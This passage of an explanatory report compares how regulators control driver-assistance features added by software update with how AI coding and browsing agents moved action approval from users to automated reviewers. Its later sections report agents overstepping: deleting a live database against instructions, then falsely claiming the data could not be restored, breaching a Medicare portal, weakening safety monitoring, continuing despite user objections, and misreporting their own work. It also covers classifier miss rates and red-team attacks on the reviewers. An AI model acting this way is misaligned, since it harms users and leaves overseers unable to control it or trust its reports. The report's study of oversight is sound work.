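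The immunity has limits. Users must still be fit to drive, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car tells the user to take over, the immunity ends after a set transition period, whether or not they have responded. A version of the attention problem therefore remains, because a user who misses the demand could still be blamed. The Act makes this less likely by requiring the car to give clear notice and enough time to respond. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer compensates injured people first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.

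The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself without monitoring, so British authorities could act against a misleading name without waiting for a crash. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, and no court has yet tested the immunity.

The Act gives no immunity to drivers who supervise Level 2 systems. If a carmaker's updates let the software handle every turn, stop and lane change but still required someone to watch, that person would remain liable for all of them until the government authorised the car as self-driving.

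## How do governments control abilities that arrive by update?

Under Britain's scheme, the government must authorise a car as self-driving before its user gets any immunity. European countries likewise require advance permission for ordinary cars through a system called type approval, in which an authority tests a vehicle type or feature before the maker may sell it or switch it on. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, says the US regulator checks afterwards, while people are already using the car.

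An American carmaker declares that a new model meets the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can audit that declaration later, as it is doing with Tesla's Cybercab. After the sale, the company may not knowingly disable equipment that a standard requires. But no federal standard covers lane centring or driver monitoring, so an update can change either one without violating a standard. NHTSA's main remaining tool is a recall for a safety defect, and it usually needs crashes or complaints to establish that a defect exists.

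Whether regulators review a change before or after its release matters for small changes too. In the United States, Tesla did not need permission for the 2025 release that relaxed its camera check on drivers. UN Regulation No 171 requires the approval file for a Level 2 system to record what the car monitors about its driver and how. A European authority would therefore probably have heard about such a change before its release, and could have asked for more tests before allowing it.

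Congress has considered reforms without adopting this model. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill from early 2026, would require a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough), but mainly for cars that need no supervising driver. A bill from Senators Markey and Blumenthal would confine automated vehicles to the conditions their makers designed them for. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026, and both would leave self-certification in place.

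### Three UN rules

Countries that apply the UN vehicle regulations generally accept one another's approvals. The United States is outside that agreement.

Regulation No 156, in force since January 2021, covers how a company manages updates of any kind. An authority inspects the company's procedures and certifies them for up to three years. Before each release, the company must work out whether the update affects anything an authority has approved, and whether it adds, alters or enables a function that was absent or switched off at approval. If the update affects the approval, the company must go back to the authority. It must also tell owners what the update changes.

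The weak point is that the company makes the first judgement about whether an update matters. The regulation makes that judgement easier to check by giving approved software an identification number. Regulation No 171 also requires this number for driver assistance.

Regulation No 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function. Its first version, also from January 2021, allowed it only at up to 60 km/h, without lane changes, on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. When the car asks the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop. In 2022, governments adopted an amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted lane changes. A later supplement, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, restricted routine lane changes to roads where the car can judge the speed of a vehicle approaching from behind.

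Regulation No 171 covers Level 2 systems and took effect in September 2024. Its original version required the driver to keep hold of the wheel and the car to check the driver's hands and eyes. The table gives the deadlines for the car to react at speeds above 10 km/h, counted from the start of the driver's lapse.

| Lapse | First warning | Stronger warning | Car begins to stop itself |
|---|---|---|---|
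| Eyes off the road | 5 seconds | 8 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Hands off the wheel | 5 seconds | 15 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Hands off, but the car confirms the driver is watching | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 30 seconds |

These limits mostly deal with drivers who have fallen asleep or collapsed. They will not save a driver who looks away at the wrong moment, because a car at 130 km/h covers about 650 metres in 18 seconds.

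Some of the UNECE rules allow features that also appeared in the American crashes. UNECE lets a carmaker count a driver as attentive again after a 0.2-second look at the road, the same threshold that kept resetting Ford's timer before the San Antonio crash. It also requires a strategy for repeated short glances, but leaves the design to the company. The compulsory lockout is weak too, because it applies after the car has had to start stopping itself more than once and ends when the driver restarts the car. George McGee, the driver in the Key Largo case, cleared his lockouts in much the same way.

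The reporting rules are better than their American equivalent in one respect: an authority could use the figures to compare crash rates before and after an update, which nobody outside Tesla can do properly in the United States. Carmakers must report every year how far their cars have driven with the system active, how often the cars began to stop because the driver did not respond, and what share of the distance drivers covered with a set speed above the limit. If the system changed significantly during the year, carmakers must separate the figures by version. They send these reports to the authority, but the regulation does not require anyone to publish them.

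They must also report crashes that cause an injury needing medical help or set off an airbag, if the system was on at impact or in the five seconds before. NHTSA's window is much longer.

### How Regulation No 171 widened

Governments have since been filling in the paragraphs that the 2024 text left blank, on hands-free driving as well as system-initiated manoeuvres.

| Version | Status | What it added |
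|---|---|---|
| Original | In force September 2024 | Lane changes and turns that the driver orders or confirms, hands on the wheel |
| 01 series of amendments | Binding since September 2025 | Requirements for hands-free driving and for system-initiated manoeuvres |
| 02 series | Adopted June 2026 | Both together on motorways; system-initiated manoeuvres on other roads with hands on the wheel |
| Supplement to the 01 series | Proposed April 2026 | Hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads |

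The 01 series aims to let systems skip "hands-on" requests, start manoeuvres, or both (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2024). It became binding because no government objected within six months (United Nations, 2025). If the 02 series follows the same timetable, it will become binding around the start of 2027. Governments adopted the 02 series at the same meetings as a new regulation for fully automated driving (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). The proposal for highway-like roads would extend the hands-free permission by adding a definition (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2026).

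The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, opposed the 02 series. ETSC's *Briefing* (2026) argues that at junctions, roundabouts and pedestrian crossings, drivers have little or no chance to override a manoeuvre the car has started unless their foot is already on the brake, yet they would still be responsible for it. ETSC also knew of no data showing that the safeguards in the earlier versions work on real roads. The lack of data seems the more serious objection, because the original version had been in force for only 16 months when the working party endorsed the 02 series, enough time for perhaps one round of annual reports.

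### Tesla's supervised system in Europe

Tesla sought approval without waiting for these amendments, and on 10 April 2026 RDW approved FSD (Supervised) for the Netherlands, partly under Regulation No 171 and partly under Article 39 of the EU's approval law. heise online's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* explains that Article 39 lets a member state make an exception for technology that the common rules do not yet cover. The applicant must show at least equivalent safety.

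Finland's transport agency, Traficom, lists the features of Tesla's system that needed the exception. Existing rules allowed hands-free driving on motorways, but Tesla's system also allowed it elsewhere. The system could also adapt its speed to the surrounding traffic when it could not reliably determine the speed limit.

RDW spent more than 18 months on the assessment. It made over 1,000 test runs of its own and used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system, according to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. Tesla submitted documents on more than 400 requirements (Electrek, 2026). This is far more scrutiny than any FSD release received in the United States before customers used it.

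The approval came with conditions. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep them ready and watch the road. If they are persistently inattentive, the car temporarily disables the system. RDW also made Tesla report every month instead of every year.

The system's safety is harder to judge. At approval, RDW called it safer than other driver-assistance systems because of its strict monitoring. In June, RDW made a weaker claim, "at least as safe". It compared test cars using FSD with the newest Teslas without it, and Tesla's engineers did at least some of the European test driving, so the result may not hold for ordinary owners.

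RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with no "relevant incidents". Tesla's own US rates imply about seven major collisions over that distance in manual driving and about three with FSD. Dutch roads are safer than American ones, which would explain part of the gap. RDW did not say what makes an incident relevant, and a narrow definition could explain the rest.

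Tesla changed the name because of Germany. On 6 October 2026 the German transport ministry called "Full Self-Driving" misleading in a public statement, since the system does not take over the whole driving task and the driver stays fully responsible. Tesla had offered the name "Tesla Assisted Driving" in talks the month before, Lambert reported, and Germany agreed to back EU-wide approval. Regulation No 171 gave the ministry some leverage, because under its introduction carmakers should not market these systems with terms that national authorities have found misleading. Tesla kept the rest of its sales pitch, still telling buyers on its German page that the car would drive them "almost anywhere" and that the future is autonomous.

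Germany also negotiated over speed. The version approved in April could drive up to 50% over the detected limit, which means 75 km/h on a 50 km/h street. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reported that RDW approved a 10% cap on 3 November. This is still looser than Regulation No 171, which bans standing margins.

Tesla also tightened its driver monitoring after pressure from France, Germany and others, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). In the United States, it has been loosening the same checks since 2024. Because the same company moved in opposite directions, Europe's requirement for permission probably explains the difference.

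Nearly a dozen countries have accepted Tesla's assisted driving system nationally. The EU's member states are due to vote on it on 15 December 2026, and approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65% of the population. A rejection would cancel the national approvals. France said on 4 December that it would vote in favour, but the Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before EU-wide approval (Jakobi (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving*).

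### China's limits on updates and advertising

China has gone further in restricting updates themselves. In February 2025 its industry ministry and market regulator told carmakers to file updates with the authorities before sending them out, and not to use them to hide defects.

A month later, on 29 March, a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on an expressway in Anhui province and killed three university students. Xiaomi said the car was travelling at 116 km/h with driver assistance on as it approached roadworks. The car warned the driver and began to slow. The driver took over, and within seconds the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h.

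On 16 April the ministry summoned about 60 industry representatives. It told them to stop using customers to test driver assistance and to get approval before updating such features in cars already sold. It also told them to drop terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" from advertisements for Level 2 systems. Tesla could not have run its FSD Beta programme under these instructions.

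A mandatory standard on software updates, which predates the crash and resembles Regulation No 156, began to apply to new models in January 2026. In September 2025 the ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, including driver monitoring, planned to take effect in 2027. The same month, Xiaomi recalled almost 117,000 SU7s because their highway assistance might not recognise or handle some extreme situations, and fixed them over the air. China therefore still allows remote fixes, but the regulator knows about them.

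Tesla began sending its assisted-driving software to some cars in China on 4 December 2026, after regulatory delays there too.

### What prior approval costs

The clearest drawback is delay. American owners first used FSD on city streets in October 2020, and Dutch owners had to wait another five and a half years. The delay may have led to deaths if supervised FSD prevents crashes, but the available data do not settle whether it does. European drivers also avoided the early versions, including the one that rolled through stop signs.

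Prior approval can also slow repairs, since a fix may need the same paperwork as a new feature. Regulation No 171 reduces this problem by letting an authority treat a change as only a "revision" of the file if it is unlikely to do appreciable harm. RDW approved the lower speed cap four weeks after Germany announced the agreement on it. That would be a long wait for an urgent fault, but the American route is not reliably faster. Tesla's fix for poor visibility needed no approval, yet in March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when owners had received it.

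Approval can also advance in small steps, like the updates themselves. Each revision may be harmless compared with the last one, and Regulation No 171 does not expressly require authorities to assess their combined effect. Exceptions accumulate too. Ford obtained one for hands-free motorway driving with BlueCruise, and Tesla then obtained one that extended hands-free driving to city streets. Under Article 40, once the EU authorises an exception, the Commission must start adapting the general rules to match. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* therefore calls the vote on Tesla's exception a major policy decision, taken by a committee that meets in private.

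Secrecy makes those steps hard for outsiders to judge. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla asked for its European safety file to stay sealed, and RDW says it cannot always share commercially sensitive details. According to ETSC, Reuters reported in June that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data. RDW replied that it had independently checked the data and statistics, which may well be true, but researchers cannot repeat the check.

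American regulators act late, but their investigations have put hundreds of Autopilot crashes, several recall filings and second-by-second crash reconstructions on the public record. Europe has no dedicated body that investigates crashes involving driver assistance, and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) wants the EU to create one. Until then, the authority that approved a system will also receive the monthly reports on its performance.

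## How have AI agents gained authority through product releases?

Makers of AI agents have also been moving approval of individual actions from people to software, and faster than carmakers did. The most detailed public record concerns Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Given a request such as fixing a bug, it reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. In March 2026 Anthropic released an optional preview in which an automated check approves those steps. Less than five months later, the company made the check the default on several paid plans.

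Claude Code chose its next step from the beginning, but the user decided whether it could take that step. These releases shifted that approval decision away from the user.

### From asking every time to asking rarely

By default, Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). This is "acts if approved" on the ten-point scale, so work stopped at the next request if the user was away.

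Users could reduce the number of prompts themselves. They could write rules that approved a type of command in advance, or choose a mode that allowed file edits inside the project folder but still required approval for most other commands. They could also turn off nearly all prompts with an option whose name begins with "dangerously".

Many users had given up much of their authority before Anthropic changed any default. By June 2026, half of those who ran Claude Code in a terminal had written a standing rule for commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and many of the rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

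Auto mode came out on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for customers on the Team plan. In this mode, a second AI model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. At first, users had to start the program with a special option to be able to select auto mode. Anthropic's *Changelog* records that this requirement ended on 16 April, when auto mode also reached Max plan subscribers. It reached the cheaper Pro plan in the week of 18 May. In June, customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft could opt in.

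| Release | Who approves an action | What still reaches the user |
|---|---|---|
| Original default | The user | Every file change and command |
| Standing rules | The user, in advance, for a whole type of command | Anything the rules do not cover |
| Accept-edits mode | Fixed rules for edits inside the project, the user for most other actions | Most commands, and edits elsewhere |
| Prompts off | Nobody | A few actions, such as certain drastic deletions |
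| Auto mode preview, 24 March 2026 | An automated check, for Team customers who turn it on | A prompt after repeated blocks |
| General availability, 10 July | The check, for anyone who selects it | A prompt after repeated blocks |
| New default, 14 August | The check, unless a Pro, Max or Team user chooses otherwise | A prompt after repeated blocks |
| Most Claude apps, late October | The check, by default on the same three plans | Not every action, as before, but some the check will not clear |
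| All plans, by November | The check, by default in new terminal and code-editor sessions | Prompts after repeated blocks, actions the user has asked to confirm, and the first attempt to read files outside the project |

The August default applied automatically only to people who had never chosen a mode. Those who had set their own default kept it, although Claude Code might offer them a one-time chance to switch. So the change mainly affected users who were still getting prompts. Users who had turned prompts off had the most to gain from a new check, but they got one only if they accepted the offer.

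Users who stay in manual mode keep seeing offers to switch to auto mode. Anthropic's documentation describes a shell command prompt where one answer both approves the command and switches the session to auto mode. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, the first standard option is to accept it and continue in auto mode. Anthropic put this choice inside the confirmation step, where a user tired of confirming will see it, while Tesla owners had to look for the equivalent choice in a settings menu.

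On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Many users of those apps do not write software, and the apps had recently gained abilities well beyond chat. Anthropic's release notes for the Claude apps list scheduled tasks in February, control of the user's computer in March, and the ability to send email and change calendars, if an administrator allows it, in July. In September Anthropic began giving ordinary conversations the same abilities as Cowork, its agent for office work.

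Some sessions still start in manual mode, including those in organisations that have applied Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law. Since a recent version, unattended runs also start in manual mode unless someone has set another mode. In these runs, the software refuses any action that needs approval and has not received it in advance.

### What the automated check decides

Most routine actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies the user's rules, then lets the agent read files and edit them inside the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most commands and requests to other services.

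Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier evaluates what an action would really do and whether the user authorised it. It receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of the code. If the agent tries to delete branches from the server the whole team uses, the classifier should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

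By default, it also blocks the agent from mass-deleting cloud storage, releasing new code to live systems, or sending sensitive data to outsiders. It allows the agent to fetch web pages and install components that the project already lists.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. The user gets a notification, but the agent keeps working without waiting for them. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the prompts return until the user approves the blocked action. Like Anthropic's limit, Tesla's 2016 lockout depended on a count of three, but it counted lapses by the driver rather than by the agent.

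Anthropic tested the launch version of the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and the classifier let about nine (17%) through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and that it was meant for people who would otherwise skip the prompts.

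By August Anthropic had made the same feature the default on three plans, even for careful reviewers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, had attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic had also run an experiment in which the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. The new default therefore rests on the judgement that careful reviewers are rare. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

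Anthropic has also loosened some of the classifier's rules and tightened others. Its early list of actions the classifier would block included uploading code directly to a project's main branch, the version that other people build on. By November the classifier allowed this by default, subject to its other rules and any protection on the server. Over the same period, the list of blocked actions grew from "more than twenty" rules to over forty entries.

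Anthropic also changed what happens when nobody is present to answer a prompt. In the early version, an unattended run ended when it reached the limit on blocked actions. In the current version, the agent skips the blocked action and keeps working.

### Permission changes in the small print

Anthropic documents such changes more openly than Tesla documented its looser camera check, but the number of changes makes them hard to keep track of. Anthropic's notes for 9 November alone list more than two dozen changes to existing behaviour, and new notes appear every few days.

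One of those entries, listed directly after one about typefaces, concerns a confirmation step that lasted six days. On 3 November Anthropic added a check that asked the user before a command or web request sent their account's email address over the network. On 9 November it narrowed the check and made it refuse instead of ask, so that other commands and scheduled runs would no longer stop and wait.

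Another change listed that day allows add-ons written by Claude to turn on without user approval when the session is in auto mode. Five days earlier, Anthropic had made automatic judgement of risky actions the default in a tool that helps developers set up new agents. Those developers' customers may never see Claude Code's settings or release notes.

Other small releases gave decisions back to users. In June, Claude Code began asking before it wrote files that can run code, even in the mode that otherwise accepts edits. In October, Anthropic added a setting that stops the agent's editing tools from changing files outside the project, whatever mode the session is in. A list of headline features would leave out both these changes and the ones that loosened controls.

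### Codex and the change of reviewer

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, started with fewer permission prompts because OpenAI had limited its workspace. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5 Codex Update* describes the earlier default, in which Codex ran in a sandbox (a restricted part of the computer) without network access. It could edit files and run commands freely inside the sandbox, and asked the user only when it needed to do something outside. The sandbox is somewhat like GM's map of approved highways, since both companies set the boundary first and allowed more freedom within it.

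In April 2026 OpenAI introduced Auto-review, which gives the decision at the boundary to a second agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its effect with a snapshot from inside the company:

| What happened to 10,000 actions | Number |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewing agent, which approved them | 713 |
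| Refused, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

In the older mode, all 720 actions outside the sandbox would have interrupted someone. With Auto-review, only three did, a 240-fold reduction. OpenAI puts the general reduction at roughly 200-fold.

OpenAI's auto-review feature shifts decision authority from people to software, which now approves actions that a person used to approve. *Auto-review*, the documentation page, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", which is accurate about permissions because the sandbox keeps the same limits on files and network access.

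The reviewing agent can overrule the user. If it refuses an action, the user can approve that exact action for one more try, but the agent reviews the request again. It considers the user's approval but may still refuse if OpenAI's or the employer's policy does not let users override that kind of refusal. Codex stops its current work after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

OpenAI has also limited its agents' authority in some cases. In August it removed the "full-auto" option from one of Codex's commands, and users now have to specify which permissions they are granting (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*). Later that month, the default sandbox still blocked network access and allowed changes only in the project folder and a temporary folder (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*). 9to5Mac reports that OpenAI at one point withheld automatic approval from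 its most powerful version of GPT-5.6 as an extra precaution.

The code editor Cursor has a mode with a similar design. The company reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats in this mode.

### A browsing agent for consumers

Claude in Chrome is an agent that clicks, types and fills in forms in the user's web browser. Anthropic at first limited who could use it, as Tesla did with FSD Beta. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*, the agent had 1,000 users on 26 August 2025 and was open to 10,000 by mid-September. Anthropic opened it to all Max plan subscribers on 24 November and to subscribers on every paid plan on 18 December.

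Anthropic also let the agent do more on each approval. In September it could work across several tabs, and users could ask to be notified when it needed their permission, so they could do something else in the meantime. In November Anthropic added scheduled tasks and "Follow a plan", which lets the user approve a plan once and have the agent carry out the whole workflow within it, without asking again until it has finished.

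A single approval of this kind isn't necessarily worse than twenty small ones. A plan shows what the agent intends to do overall, which is hard to see from a request to click a button, and the user reads it before the agent acts. But the user also approves the plan before the agent has seen most of the pages it will visit. If one of them doesn't fit the plan, the agent decides how to respond.

In August 2026 Anthropic turned the Claude in Chrome extension's side panel into a Cowork session, so people could start a task in a browser tab and finish it on their phone. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* notes that the agent uses the person's existing logins, so it can act on any site where they are already signed in. The extension became generally available on 26 August, a year to the day after the first 1,000 people received it. In October Anthropic tightened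 permissions for programmers who use the extension from the editor VS Code. Claude now asks them before browser actions in every session, until they allow a site for the rest of that session.

### Why the makers removed the prompts

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that frequent approval prompts make people less safe. Users approve almost all of them, which suggests that many have stopped reading them. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who turn off the restrictions, write rules so broad that they cover almost anything, or approve commands they do not understand. Addy Osmani, a software engineer, calls the resulting overbroad access "permission laundering" (*Agentic Autonomy Levels*, 2026).

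Elon Musk made much the same argument for looser camera checks on Tesla drivers. Anthropic has better evidence for its version because it has published how many users had loosened their settings. But the argument supports any remedy that reduces pointless prompts, not just automatic approval. OpenAI itself advises users who see too many reviews to adjust the sandbox first, by adding narrow exceptions for the work they do most.

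The second reason is that agents can now work for hours, and a prompt every few minutes wastes most of that time. Anthropic's article *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro described starting an agent at 10 p.m. and finding three proposed code changes in the morning. He often runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to.

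Anthropic also reports that, among business customers who adopted auto mode, users produced about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. The figure probably overstates the effect, because the heaviest users have the most reason to adopt auto mode. It also counts proposals regardless of their quality. Anthropic has a commercial interest in long runs, since it sells models designed for them.

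The customers Vorwerck interviewed kept some decisions for themselves. The Nuro engineer goes back to approving actions by hand when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him. A manager at Garner Health does not let auto mode approve messages to other people. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks each action when he works on live systems, and told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." All three work at companies with staff who configure these tools, and most users of a consumer app do not have that help.

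Simon Willison, an independent developer who writes about the security of AI agents, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not produce safe behaviour. But he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, especially on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file (Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. Willison called these "big claims" that he would love to believe, but he was not sure any version of auto mode could stop an attack that uses a malicious third-party software package. He would rather find a productive way to run agents without giving them access to data and tools that could do harm.

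### When agents did more than their users meant

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents misbehaved. These include Claude deleting branches from a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and trying to restructure a live database. Anthropic attributes these cases to overeagerness, meaning the agent pursued the user's goal but took steps the user had not authorised. When a user wrote "cancel my job" without specifying which one, for example, the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

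Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In another, it tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster, and had queued deletions that would have ended training runs on hundreds of processors. In the third, Claude chose a role with full administrative control when the request was for read-only access to billing data. A person could have missed any of these in a long series of prompts. But prompts do sometimes work, since some of the 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's test set came from sessions where an employee had refused the request.

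The best-known case outside the large AI companies happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit and had told it to make no more changes without his permission. According to his posts at the time, the agent deleted his live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then told him wrongly that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

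Lemkin had given an instruction, but the software had no confirmation step to make the agent wait for him. Replit responded by putting the live data out of the agent's reach. Claude Code's classifier treats a sentence such as "don't push" as a reason to block the action, but the software does not store such instructions from the conversation as rules, so Anthropic tells users who need a guarantee to write a formal rule.

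By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). In June, one of its agents breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". ABC News reported in October that some OpenAI agents had also treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

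These cases show that agents from several companies have overstepped, sometimes on systems belonging to people who never agreed to use the agents. They don't show how often this happens, because the companies choose what to disclose and do not publish the number of actions their agents take. They also don't show that removing approval prompts made such incidents more common. The Replit deletion happened eight months before auto mode existed, and the public accounts of most other cases omit which approval setting was on. Crash investigators had a similar problem when they could not tell which mode a car was in, but they could at least ask the manufacturer for the data.

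## Do people supervise AI agents better than they supervise cars?

Anthropic and OpenAI removed permission prompts partly because users approved nearly all of them. The available figures suggest that people stop few bad actions when they approve commands one at a time, so removing the prompts may not have made agents much more dangerous. People seem to do better when they judge a plan or finished work, though they still miss many errors.

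No published study seems to have compared the same people supervising a car and an agent. A driver has to notice a hazard within seconds while the car keeps moving. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) describes how developers oversee software agents by setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Most of these leave more time to think than a driver gets. But in routine approvals, people supervise agents at least as carelessly as they supervise cars.

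### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approval, meaning the agent never stopped to ask permission. The share was over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. The data predate Anthropic's release of auto mode, so no classifier was checking the agent's actions in place of these users.

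The most experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops for any reason.) Turns at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Half of all turns still lasted less than about 45 seconds.

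Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves every action can reject a bad one at the prompt and rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. The pessimistic interpretation is that supervision weakens, because auto-approval removes a check on every action in a session, and interrupting one turn in eleven may not make up for that.

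People's reasons for interrupting Claude only partly support the optimistic reading. In 32% of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample, the user supplied missing context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

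Another weakness of the comparison between new and experienced users is that it covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study in February had therefore averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start. More auto-approval also does not necessarily mean more trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep work moving.

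Independent data show less sign that users move to actively watching agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them. Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and the rate stayed stable over the months of the study. Meanwhile, the share of sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the code the developer kept rose from under 20% to over 50%. This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's finding, because *SWE-chat* tracked changes over calendar time rather than as each user gained experience.

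These developers often intervened, but mostly after the agent had finished a turn. They corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Claude also gave them little help in deciding when to check its work. It asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, whereas Anthropic had found that it asked questions more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues call the gap surprising, and differences between the two groups of users might explain it.

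Objecting afterwards works well if the user can undo the damage, which is usually possible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer service were irreversible. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions, some of them from the same collection as Baumann's. In about 90% of the failures it found, the harm was wasted effort or lost trust rather than irreversible damage to a system. But the study counted a failure only if the developer complained about it, so errors that nobody noticed are missing. In almost 23% of the failures, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by announcing success too early, and a user who relies on the agent's summary will tend to miss such failures.

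When an action can't be undone, watching the agent helps only if the user has time to intervene and the agent obeys. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of incidents, describes a group of 60 in which supervision came too late or lacked a checkpoint. In 54 of them, the user regained control only after a consequential action had begun or finished. In another group of 42, people tried to take control. In 25 of these, the agent carried on or escalated despite the user's objections, and in the other 17, its actions continued after an attempt to interrupt. These are collected failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often users stop an agent in time.

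### One dangerous command

When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default, it also published an experiment on how many dangerous commands people stop. It had hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

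The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic published enough of the counts to work out the rest by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that got past the classifier. Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, so people reviewing at this level would add almost nothing as a second check.

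Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Bainbridge described a similar decline within a single sitting among people watching displays where little happens, and the field trials found that drivers' attention declined over weeks of use.

Fatigue can't be the main reason for the testers' poor results, since they missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. It may not account for the whole decline either. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how the researchers chose when to show the dangerous command. If they showed it after a fixed time, the testers who had answered 50 prompts by then would be the fastest clickers, who may have been careless from the start.

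### How much the experiment proves

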